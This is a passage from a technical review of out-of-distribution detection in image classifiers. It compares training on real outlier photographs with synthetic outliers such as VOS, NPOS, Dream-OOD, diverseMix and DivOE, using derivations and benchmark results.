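Blends and slightly disturbed vectors did much worse than no outliers, presumably because many of them still looked like familiar objects. Pure noise, which is not designed to lie near any class, came within 2.7 points of VOS. These results suggest that keeping outliers out of the familiar region matters a great deal and that placing them close to its edge helps less.

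### NPOS: noise around isolated training points

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS), object that real classes need not form Gaussian clusters. If a class's vectors form a crescent, for example, their mean may lie in the hollow, where there are no training examples. VOS would give this empty spot the highest density and so never keep a draw from it as an outlier. NPOS instead uses distances to actual training examples.

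It takes the training vectors, scaled to length 1, and produces new vectors in three steps. First, it measures how isolated each training vector $z$ is by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor $z_{(k)}$ in the set $\mathbb{Z}$ of all training vectors:

$$d_k(z, \mathbb{Z}) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The vectors with the largest distances become the boundary set. Tao and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 100 to 500 and found little difference. Second, NPOS adds Gaussian noise to each boundary vector $h(x_i)$ several times:

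$$v_{i,1}, \dots, v_{i,p} \sim \mathcal{N}(h(x_i), \sigma^2 I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ means that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Third, it measures the distance from each draw to its own $k$-th nearest training vector, and keeps the farthest draw:

$$v_i^{*} = \arg\max_{v_{i,j}} \; d_k(v_{i,j}, \mathbb{Z})$$

If three draws around a boundary vector have distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, NPOS keeps the third.

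The procedure is a shortcut for rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from part of a distribution. The full version would pick a training vector at random, add noise, and accept the result only if the estimated density there was below a threshold. It would reject most draws, because most training vectors lie in dense regions. The shortcut avoids this waste by starting from isolated vectors, but it keeps the farthest of a few draws instead of applying the threshold, and that draw may still be close to the data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS while teaching a model new classes over time, warns that some of the resulting outliers can lie inside the training data.

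NPOS also uses a different classification loss, which pulls the vectors of each class close together. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP image model on 100 ImageNet classes, varying both the loss and the sampling method. The table gives the average FPR95 over four sets of novel images.

| Sampling method | Ordinary classification loss | Loss that makes classes compact |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
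| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

The choice of sampling method hardly mattered with the ordinary loss. NPOS had a large advantage only when the classes were compact, which makes sense because distances between neighbors are a better guide to the edge of a tight cluster. The advantage shrank with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS with the compact loss, and both had an AUROC of 91.2%.

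### Dream-OOD: decoding the samples into images

A feature-space outlier is a vector, so people cannot look at it to check whether it makes sense, and it lacks the fine visual detail of an image. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which turns such vectors into images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. Dream-OOD samples a vector and uses it in place of a text prompt, because it is hard to write a prompt for something just outside the class "jellyfish" without knowing what it looks like.

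The method uses the training images, their class names, and a pretrained Stable Diffusion model. Stable Diffusion's text encoder converts each class name into a vector. A new image encoder then learns to give each training image a vector close to that of its class name and far from those of the other class names. Images and words now share one space, and Stable Diffusion can generate an image from a vector in that space even if no word corresponds to it.

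Like NPOS, Dream-OOD finds isolated image vectors in this space, adds noise to them and keeps the farthest samples. It rescales each sample to the length of the original class-name vector and substitutes it for the class name in the prompt "A high-quality photo of a [class]", from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. Du, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 images for each of 100 classes and trained a classifier with an energy-based loss to separate them from the real training images.

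One of their experiments tests the boundary argument better than the earlier comparison of photographs and noise, because it keeps the generator and the number of images the same. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of the 900 other ImageNet classes instead of sampling near the familiar classes. The average AUROC was 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD, which samples around the training data, and 89.5% for an energy score with no outliers. So realistic pictures of unfamiliar things were not enough. The exact sampling method seems less important, since adding learned noise to the class-name vectors gave 91.5%.

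### Why supporters want outliers to depend on the training data

All four methods compute every sample from the training data:

| Method | What keeps samples near the training data | What keeps them outside it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | They must pass for training images | The classifier must be unsure about them | Images |
| VOS | They come from a Gaussian fitted to one class | Only the least likely draw remains | Vectors |
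| NPOS | Each starts from a training vector | It starts from an isolated vector, and only the farthest draw remains | Vectors |
| Dream-OOD | As in NPOS | As in NPOS | Images |

Dream-OOD gains outside knowledge from Stable Diffusion, which learned from 5 billion captioned images, but the detector's training data still determines which vectors Stable Diffusion receives. Other methods depend on the training data in different ways. For example, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes SSOD, which uses the backgrounds of familiar images as outliers.

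Supporters see this dependence on familiar data as a strength, because developers have that data but cannot know what novel inputs will look like, so anyone collecting an outlier set has to guess. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, presents VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD as a single program for teaching models what they don't know "without having explicit knowledge about unknowns".

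Tao and colleagues make this argument precise in the theory behind NPOS. They define a novel input as one with low probability under the training distribution. The ideal boundary is where that probability drops below a chosen level, such as one that excludes the rarest 5% of familiar inputs. By this definition, the training data alone determines the boundary, and outliers only serve to teach it to the network.

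Lee and colleagues show what can happen when the guess is wrong. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as its outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it detected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%. But its detection of Tiny ImageNet pictures fell from 13.6% to 9.9%, and of scenes from 14.0% to 10.5%. The GAN method detected 39.1% of scenes. It had the advantage of being tuned on samples from each test set, but the harm from the badly chosen real outliers does not depend on that comparison. The choice was a matter of luck, because when they used CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a house-number classifier, detection of the other test sets rose from about half to 100%.

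Outliers computed from the training data can also change during training. VOS updates its means and covariance as the network learns, so its samples move with the boundary. A collected set stays the same, and developers who add a class to the model have to find and remove any examples of that class from the set. Du and colleagues had to do similar cleaning when they compared VOS with real outliers, to make sure that the outliers contained no PASCAL VOC objects. VOS, which needed no such cleaning, performed nearly as well as the real outliers in that test.

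The argument's weak point is that it defines novel inputs as improbable in the feature space, which they need not be. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, in a dense region where VOS and NPOS are designed not to put outliers. Training on samples from the edge of the feature distribution would help detect the dogs only if it also changed the features.

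## The case that coverage matters more than origin

A third view is that the coverage of the outliers matters more than their origin. Coverage is how much of the space of possible novel inputs the outliers represent, and it matters because a detector learns whatever separates its training data from the outliers it has seen. On this view, a large web collection works because it contains almost everything that people photograph, and synthetic samples from the edge of the training data work if the novel inputs also fall there.

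### What the best possible detector learns

Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of familiar examples and outliers, and outputs the probability $c(x)$ that an input is familiar. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the familiar data and $q(x)$ the density of the outliers. The average log loss at $x$ is then proportional to

$$-p(x)\log c(x) - q(x)\log\big(1-c(x)\big)$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is zero when $p/c = q/(1-c)$, which gives

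$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is the previous section's formula for artificial outliers, with as many outliers as familiar examples. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) start from it to compare detectors in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The formula depends on the outliers only through their density, so a photograph and a generated image at the same $x$ count the same. It is undefined where both densities are zero, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers that could in principle fall anywhere in the input space.

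A one-dimensional example shows how much the answer depends on $q$. The familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One developer draws boundary outliers equally from two normal distributions, with means 3 and −3 and standard deviation 0.5. Another draws broad outliers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

| Input | Familiar density | Boundary outlier density | Broad outlier density | $c(x)$ with boundary outliers | $c(x)$ with broad outliers |
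|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.00000001 | 0.080 | Near 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.399 | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.011 | Near 1 | Near 0 |

With boundary outliers, the best detector is more confident that an input at 3 is novel than it is with broad outliers. But it wrongly classifies an input at 10 as familiar, because the familiar density there, though minute, is still vastly larger than the boundary outlier density. It classifies inputs as novel only between 2 and 6 on either side of zero, whereas the best detector with broad outliers classifies everything beyond 1.83 on either side as novel.

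The firmer answer at 3 has little practical value. If both developers set their thresholds to accept 95% of familiar inputs, both detectors start rejecting at about 1.96 and so reject 3. The boundary detector then starts accepting again just past 6. If the threshold is $c = 0.5$ instead, the detector trained with broad outliers rejects more familiar inputs, 6.7% compared with 4.6% for the boundary detector.

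### Why the outliers matter more than the loss

Outlier exposure does not produce $c(x)$ directly, but the same ratio determines its result. An input at $x$ is familiar with probability $c(x)$, in which case the training target is its class label. Otherwise it is an outlier, and the target is $1/K$ for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average target, so the best classifier outputs

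$$p_y(x) = c(x)\,P(y \mid x) + \frac{1-c(x)}{K}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ if the input is familiar. The weight $\lambda$ in the OE loss multiplies $q$ in the ratio, as a larger number of outliers would. The top probability, which serves as the confidence score, is

$$\frac{1}{K} + c(x)\left[\max_y P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right]$$

An input that would belong to one of three classes with 90% certainty has a score of 0.90 if $c(x)$ is 1, but only 0.34 if $c(x)$ is 0.011.

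Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this result. They also prove that training with Liu and colleagues' energy loss, or with an added "unknown" class, leads to $c(x)$ itself or to a score that ranks inputs in the same order. These results describe an ideal classifier with unlimited data, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained real classifiers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and almost nine million OpenImages photographs as outliers. Without outliers, the average FPR95 over seven novel test sets was 53.0%. With outliers, it ranged from 15.2% to 19.6% across four methods: outlier exposure, the energy loss, an "unknown" class and a separate familiar-or-novel output.

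Changing the outliers made a much larger difference. The table shows the percentage of novel images that an outlier exposure classifier wrongly accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Novel images | Outliers: 80 Million Tiny Images | Outliers: OpenImages | Outliers: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images like the outliers | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 54.1% | 60.6% |
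| Classrooms | 2.0% | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.7% | 0.5% | 76.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Smooth noise | 0.1% | 0.0% | 41.3% |

The house numbers are real photographs, and the classifier learned to reject them almost perfectly, but it still accepted three quarters of the faces. Training details differed a little between the columns, but hardly enough to explain gaps of this size. The result agrees with the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that house numbers made poor outliers for CIFAR-10, and it is strong evidence that real origin alone is not enough. The figure for CIFAR-100 in the first column is low because the CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

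The formula for outlier exposure also has a weakness that no amount of coverage can remove. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of each coin has a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. For a photograph of the common side, every class is equally likely, so the bracket in the formula is zero and the score is $1/K$ whatever the value of $c(x)$. A poker chip also gets $1/K$. Even if the training set were full of poker chips, the classifier's confidence could not distinguish a chip from the common side of a coin, although a separate familiar-or-novel output easily could. The example illustrates Li and colleagues' objection that outlier exposure uses label uncertainty as a proxy for novelty.

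### What networks do where there are no outliers

The answer for $x = 10$ in the one-dimensional example is somewhat doubtful because it depends on densities of around 10⁻²³ and 10⁻⁴³, and no realistic training set contains any information about densities that small. A real network has to extrapolate, and it may reject 10 anyway.

For positive $x$, the logarithm of $p/q$ with boundary outliers is $1.5x^2 - 12x + 18$. It falls until $x = 4$, then rises and becomes positive again past 6. But only about one boundary outlier in 740 lies farther from zero than 4.5, so the training data cover the fall but little of the rise. Far from the data, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line. If that line continues the downward trend, the network will classify 10 as novel with high confidence. Lee and colleagues saw similar helpful extrapolation in their two-dimensional example, where outliers from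 a small square kept confidence low throughout a larger one.

Image detectors can also learn to reject kinds of outliers they weren't trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an output to separate familiar images from novel ones, using OpenImages photographs as the outliers, and it rejected every image of uniform noise. When they used images of house numbers as the outliers instead, the same kind of output accepted all the noise. Combining that output with the classifier's own confidence solved the problem for CIFAR-10, but for CIFAR-100 the combined score still accepted every noise image. So extrapolation can make up for missing coverage, but developers can't rely on it.

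Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers tend to become certain of some class far from the training data, which is a further reason for caution. If the network has a separate output for "novel", it may become certain of that one and correctly reject the input. An outlier exposure classifier has outputs only for familiar classes, so growing certainty makes it accept the input. However, the proof does not apply directly to images.

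Confidence far from the training data depends partly on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, which compute each logit by adding up bell-shaped functions centered on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every such function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the class probabilities approach $1/K$, even without training on outliers there. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

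### Why noise does not cover photographs

If coverage were only a matter of leaving no gaps, uniform noise would be the ideal outlier set, because it gives every possible image the same probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues show what a perfect detector would learn from it. With the pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the density of uniform noise is 1 everywhere, so

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+1}$$

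This rises whenever $p(x)$ rises, so the detector ranks images exactly as a density model of the familiar data would. Such models are often poor novelty detectors. The PixelCNN++ model described earlier, for example, assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on.

A detector trained on noise gets almost no training in telling one kind of photograph from another, because choosing a small color image's 3,072 pixel values at random will almost never produce anything that looks like a photograph.

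Coverage helps only where the outliers appear often enough for the network to learn from them and where novel inputs are likely to occur. Origin therefore still partly matters, because a web collection concentrates on scenes and objects that exist, which is hard to achieve without real images or a generator trained on them. But even a wide range of realistic images may not be enough. In the Dream-OOD experiments, generated pictures of 900 other ImageNet classes were worse outliers than pictures generated around the training classes. This is consistent with the coverage view if the second set covered the more important region, but that would have been hard to predict in advance.

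### Knowledge of one kind of novelty may not transfer

Li and colleagues tested whether the features that reveal one kind of novelty also reveal others. They used networks trained on ImageNet and a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Most of the features' many dimensions may be irrelevant to a particular novelty. To find the relevant ones, they analyzed the features of the familiar and novel images together and kept only a few main directions of variation, which gave the method an unrealistic advantage.

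Choosing the directions for each novel test set in this way raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting new object classes made the detector significantly worse at detecting close-up textures and photographs of plants and animals. A developer who tunes a detector on one set of novel images may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

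This experiment shows that different kinds of novelty call for different features. It leaves open whether a broad outlier set could teach a network enough of those features, because it did not involve training with outliers, which can create new features as well as select among existing ones.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues did train with outliers. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an additional "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "unseen" class. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using only two outlier classes is an extreme case, but the result is what the coverage view predicts. Li and colleagues argue that the outliers must represent the novel inputs the model will encounter,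 and that this is often unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where the surprises differ each time.

### What wide coverage can cost in accuracy

Familiar objects can also look different, for example when a camera blurs an image or a hospital buys a different scanner. Researchers call this covariate shift. The correct label stays the same, so most developers would want the model to predict it instead of abstaining.

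Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted or newly sourced images of the kinds of objects it was trained on. The test set combined images from two other collections with CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression.

The ratio $p/(p+q)$ may explain the loss. A blurred photo of a cat lies where the training data are sparse. If the outliers are dense there, the best classifier treats the photo as an outlier and spreads probability over all the classes. Wide coverage can therefore make a classifier less tolerant of changes in appearance, unless the training data include those changes. The experiment does not prove this explanation, since it used a single outlier set and did not test whether a narrower one would have done less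 harm.

Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost none, with 95.1% accuracy after outlier exposure and 95.2% after ordinary training, so the loss may depend on the outlier set or the training details. The loss under covariate shift is more concerning because the standard accuracy test would not reveal it.

### diverseMix: a theorem about diversity

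If coverage matters more than origin, developers with a limited set of real outliers could use synthetic methods to extend it. diverseMix, the method introduced in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024), does this by blending pairs of real outliers. The paper also gives a theorem about why a more diverse outlier set should help.

They treat a detector $h$ as a function that labels each input familiar or novel. Let $\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}$ be the set of detectors that make as few errors as possible on the familiar data and the available outliers, and let $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ be a detector that does as well as possible on all novel inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the detector's error on future inputs is at most

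$$\hat\epsilon(h) + \epsilon(h, h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon(h', h^*_{\text{ood}}) + \mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

The first term is the error on the training data, and the second measures disagreement with a detector $h^*_{\text{aux}}$ that is ideal for those data. Good training makes both small. The last three terms depend on the complexity of the network, the number $M$ of training examples and the lowest error that any detector could achieve.

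The third term is the important one. It measures how badly a detector can do on novel inputs in general while still fitting the training data as well as possible. In the one-dimensional example, one detector might reject only inputs whose distance from zero is between 2 and 6, while another rejects everything farther than 2. Both fit the boundary outliers about equally well, but only the second rejects 10. More training on the same outliers would not reveal which is better, but adding outliers near 10 would rule out the first.

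The theorem generalizes this step. If a new outlier set contains all the old kinds and some others, fewer detectors fit it. The worst of these cannot be worse than before, so the limit on the error stays the same or falls.

This is a useful explanation, but a weaker guarantee than the "provably" in the title suggests. The theorem compares upper limits on the error, and a lower limit does not ensure a lower error. It also depends on several assumptions:

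- Some detector in the chosen family handles both the collected outliers and all other novel inputs as well as possible. Yao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that sufficiently wide ReLU networks can approximate any suitable function.
- No outlier is really a familiar input. In the CIFAR experiments, the outliers came from ImageNet, some of whose classes overlap with CIFAR's. Yao and colleagues relied on random cropping to cut the familiar objects out of most images.
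- A blend of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class, provided that neither image dominates. The proof then takes it for granted that the blend belongs to no other outlier class either.

The one-dimensional example shows why the last assumption needs care. Every blend of outliers at 3 and −3 lies between them, so blending can never reach 10, and an equal blend lands on 0, the most typical familiar value. Blended images are much less likely to resemble familiar data, because a blend of two unrelated photographs rarely looks like a third object. But blending images still only fills in the space between existing outliers and cannot extend the set beyond them.

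### How diverseMix blends outliers, and how much it helps

For each batch of outliers, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the current model's familiarity score for each outlier. A high score means that the model still takes the outlier for something familiar.
2. Pair the outliers at random.
3. Convert the two scores in each pair into weights $s_i$ and $s_j$ that sum to 1, using a softmax with a temperature.
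4. Draw a mixing proportion $\lambda$ from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha s_i, \alpha s_j)$, whose average is $s_i$.
5. Train on the blended image $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ as an outlier.

Suppose two outliers have scores of 12 and 2. At the temperature of 10 used for CIFAR, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so on average 73% of the blend comes from the outlier that the model handles worse. Ordinary mixup, the older technique that diverseMix adapts, doesn't use the scores, so on average each image makes up half of the blend.

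The table shows the percentage of novel images wrongly accepted, averaged over six test sets. POEM is an earlier method that selects the most useful examples from a large collection of real data.

| Training with real outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| POEM | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| diverseMix without the blending | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Ordinary mixup of outliers | 4.0% | 12.6% |
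| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

The third and fifth rows give the cleanest comparison, because some of the other baseline figures come from an earlier paper. Blending reduced the error by almost two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by almost half on CIFAR-100. The advantage over POEM is convincing only on CIFAR-100, because on CIFAR-10 it is 0.6 points, about as large as the variation between POEM's training runs.

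Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to new content in the blends. They report that adding noise to outliers or masking small patches, neither of which changes the content, made detection worse than leaving the outliers unchanged. Their results for altering colors are inconsistent, with an error on CIFAR-100 of 24.4% in one table and 14.5% in another. If the second figure is right, a change that adds no new content also helped somewhat, though less than blending.

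They also tested diversity separately from size, which the class-count experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues may not have done. Cutting the ImageNet outliers to 10% while keeping all 1,000 classes hardly affected detection. When they kept the number of images at that level and cut the classes from 1,000 to 100, every method they tested did significantly worse. This is some of the best evidence that coverage matters, but all the outliers started as real photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic outliers with the same coverage would do as well.

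With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, blending improved only far novelty, and plain outlier exposure remained slightly better on near novelty.

### Extrapolating from real outliers

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, change individual outliers instead of blending them. Their method, DivOE, takes a share of each batch, often half, and adjusts the pixels of each image in several small steps. Every step follows

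$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{OE}}(f(x))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows how to change each pixel to increase the outlier loss $\ell_{\text{OE}}$, which rises as the classifier becomes more confident. After each step, the method limits every pixel to a small range around its original value. Training then lowers the classifier's confidence on both the changed and the unchanged outliers. If the classifier labels a picture of a school bus as a truck, for example, the changes increase its confidence in that label, although a person would still see a school bus.

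Hein and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of search with noise images. A classifier trained on noise alone was still highly confident about images only slightly different from the noise. So for each noise image, they trained it on the nearby image that produced the highest confidence. This also lowered its confidence on unrelated collections of real images. Separate examples can evidently leave nearby images uncovered, and this kind of search finds those images so the classifier can be trained on them.

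DivOE therefore widens coverage differently from diverseMix. It adds versions of existing outliers that the current model gets wrong, but no new kinds of object. The gains over outlier exposure were modest. FPR95 fell from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. DivOE also improved five other methods that train with real outliers, including POEM, on both CIFAR collections.

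Extrapolating every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than extrapolating none, and allowing very large pixel changes removed most of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues take the first result as a reason to make the outlier set diverse as well as difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their test of hard examples.

The improvement may also depend on the original outliers. Yao and colleagues found DivOE slightly better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10 (11.4% compared with 9.7%). They used outliers from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, which has only 200. Extrapolation may add less when the real set is already broad, but this is a guess, because the two papers also used different training procedures.

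## What direct comparisons on images show

A fair comparison of real and synthetic outliers would use the same network, the same number of outliers and equally careful tuning for both. None of the comparisons below meets all three conditions, though some come close.

### Outlier exposure and VOS on the same benchmark

The fairest results come from OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, three times with each method and averaged the scores. They used each method's original published settings where possible, and chose the best version of the classifier from each training run using novel images whose classes do not appear in the test.

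The real outliers also came from separate classes. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet leaves out and removed 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, they used the other 800. The numbers of real and synthetic outliers were not equal, and equal numbers would be hard to achieve because VOS keeps producing new vectors as the network trains.

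The table gives the AUROC, first for near novelty and then for far novelty. The first two rows use the same ordinary classifier with different novelty scores.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top probability | 88.0 / 90.7% | 80.3 / 77.8% | 83.3 / 90.1% |
| No outliers, energy | 87.6 / 91.2% | 80.9 / 79.8% | 82.5 / 90.9% |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8% | 80.9 / 81.3% | 82.5 / 91.0% |
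| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.8 / 96.0% | 88.3 / 81.4% | 84.8 / 89.0% |

On near novelty, real outliers scored higher than VOS on all three datasets, by about 7 points on both CIFAR datasets and 2 on ImageNet-200. On far novelty, they scored 5 points higher on CIFAR-10, the same on CIFAR-100 and 2 points lower on ImageNet-200. Classification accuracy hardly differed. Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li co-authored the benchmark and had also helped to invent VOS, so a bias against it is unlikely.

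VOS trains the network's energy, so the energy score is its natural baseline. VOS is within 0.4 points of that baseline in five of the six comparisons and 1.5 points above it in the other, far novelty on CIFAR-100. The table therefore compares real outliers with a synthetic method that had almost no effect in this setting, and it shows little about what more effective synthetic outliers could do.

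NPOS, which adds noise to isolated training points, had a much larger effect. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 3.9 points below the top-probability baseline on near novelty (79.4%) and 4.4 points above it on far novelty (94.5%). This is the opposite of the common claim that synthetic outliers help only near the training data. On near novelty, NPOS also scored lower than training without outliers on CIFAR-100 (78.4%) but somewhat higher on CIFAR-10 (89.8%).

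Some of these differences may come from the loss that NPOS uses to make classes compact. CIDER also makes classes compact but uses no outliers. On ImageNet-200, it scored 80.6% on near novelty and 90.7% on far novelty. If the two losses are similar enough to compare, the synthetic outliers added nearly 4 points on far novelty. The 1-point difference on near novelty is smaller than the variation between CIDER's runs.

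Training with real images did not guarantee a good result either, which suggests that how a method uses outliers can matter as much as whether they are real. Zhang and colleagues tested three other methods that train with real outliers. MixOE, which blends the outliers with familiar images, scored 88.7% and 91.9% on CIFAR-10, only about a point above the top-probability baseline. Its near score on CIFAR-100 was 81.0%, less than a point above the baseline. MCD and UDG scored 77.1% and 78.0% on near novelty for CIFAR-100, both below the baseline.

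Methods that use neither real nor synthetic outliers sometimes beat outlier exposure on far novelty. G-ODIN, which changes how the network computes its confidence, reached 85.7% on CIFAR-100. ASH, which removes many of the network's late-layer activations at test time, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200.

### Where the real outliers helped

Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test novelties resemble them. In their CIFAR-100 example, the training outliers come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets.

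This could explain the whole gain, since all of it could come from Tiny ImageNet. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, report the same top-probability baseline as 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which average to the 80.3% in the table. If outlier exposure left the CIFAR-10 score unchanged, a score of 98.1% on Tiny ImageNet would produce its average of 88.3%. An unchanged CIFAR-10 score is plausible because Hendrycks and colleagues had found that real outliers barely changed a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10.

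The ImageNet-200 results also fit this explanation. Real outliers raised the near score by 1.5 points and lowered the far score by 1.1, and one of the near test sets, SSB-hard, comes from a larger version of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 fits less well, because real outliers improved its far score by 5.3 points even though the far test sets contain digits, textures and scenes. Resemblance probably accounts for much of the advantage on CIFAR-100, but real outliers must also help in some other way.

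The benchmark has no comparison on the full ImageNet dataset, where all 1,000 classes serve as familiar data. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run VOS and NPOS at that scale, and they found it hard to collect real outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

### Dream-OOD against real photographs

The 2018 GAN comparison left open whether a better image generator would produce better outliers. Du and colleagues tested this with Dream-OOD, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and a ResNet-34 classifier. They compared 100,000 generated images with 300,000 real ones from a collection that excludes CIFAR-100's classes. FPR95 is the share of novel images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

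| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| Images from the 2018 GAN method | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| 300,000 real images | 54.3% | 91.3% |
| 100,000 Dream-OOD images | 40.3% | 90.2% |

The generated images did clearly better on FPR95 and slightly worse on AUROC. They also did far better than the GAN images, so the 2018 result was at least partly due to the particular GAN used.

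The comparison used the same network for real and synthetic outliers. The real set was three times as large, but this probably mattered little, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no benefit from using more than 50,000 real images. Tuning is a bigger concern. Du and colleagues had set the weight of the outlier loss to 2.5 for Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, and they describe the training configuration as the same for both sets, so real images might have done better with a different weight.

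The average also combines very uneven results. The Dream-OOD detector wrongly accepted 1.1% of the images in iSUN but 70.9% of those in Places365, although both sets consist of scene photographs. Its average over the four test sets other than iSUN was 50.1%, so much of its lead on FPR95 may depend on iSUN alone.

### Why FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 does not reflect how low a detector scored the novel images it missed. With 100 familiar images, a detector catches a novel image at the 95% threshold if that image scores higher than at least 95 of the familiar ones.

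| Detector | Novel images caught | Novel images missed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, each scoring above all 100 familiar images | 4, each scoring above 75 | 40% | 90% |
| B | 5, each scoring above all 100 | 5, each scoring above 82 | 50% | 91% |

Detector A misses fewer novel images than B, but it scores its misses as more familiar than B scores its own. A's AUROC is (6 × 100 + 4 × 75)/1,000, or 90%, and the same calculation for B gives 91%.

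The published figures show that this also happened with Dream-OOD. Let $F$ be the FPR95, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average shares of familiar images that score below a caught and a missed novel image. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-F)\,a + F\,b$$

By definition, $a$ lies between 95% and 100%, which puts $b$ between 76% and 83% for Dream-OOD and between 84% and 88% for the detector trained on real images. So that detector missed more images at this threshold, but the ones it missed came closer to being caught.

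Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms a developer can tolerate. If the developer in the invented example rejects 20% of familiar images instead of 5%, detector B catches every novel image, while A still misses four. At the usual setting, which accepts 95% of familiar images, Dream-OOD performs better.

Shen and colleagues found the same disagreement between two methods that both used real outliers, so it is not specific to synthetic data.

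### A comparison that used noise in place of real images

Zhao and colleagues also appear to show synthetic outliers beating real ones. Their method, Confidence Amendment, starts with an image of random noise and changes it in 1,000 small steps until a trained classifier classifies it with high confidence. A second network learns from the images at every stage. Its training target is close to uniform over the classes for early images and follows the first classifier's predictions for later ones. The stronger version also uses the original training images to guide the changes.

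They compared it with three methods other researchers had developed for auxiliary outliers: DivOE, DOS and GReg. GReg penalizes abrupt changes in the novelty score around each training example. The table gives the average AUROC over eight test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DivOE | 91.1% | 77.9% |
| DOS | 92.2% | 81.5% |
| GReg | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Confidence Amendment | 96.0% | 85.2% |

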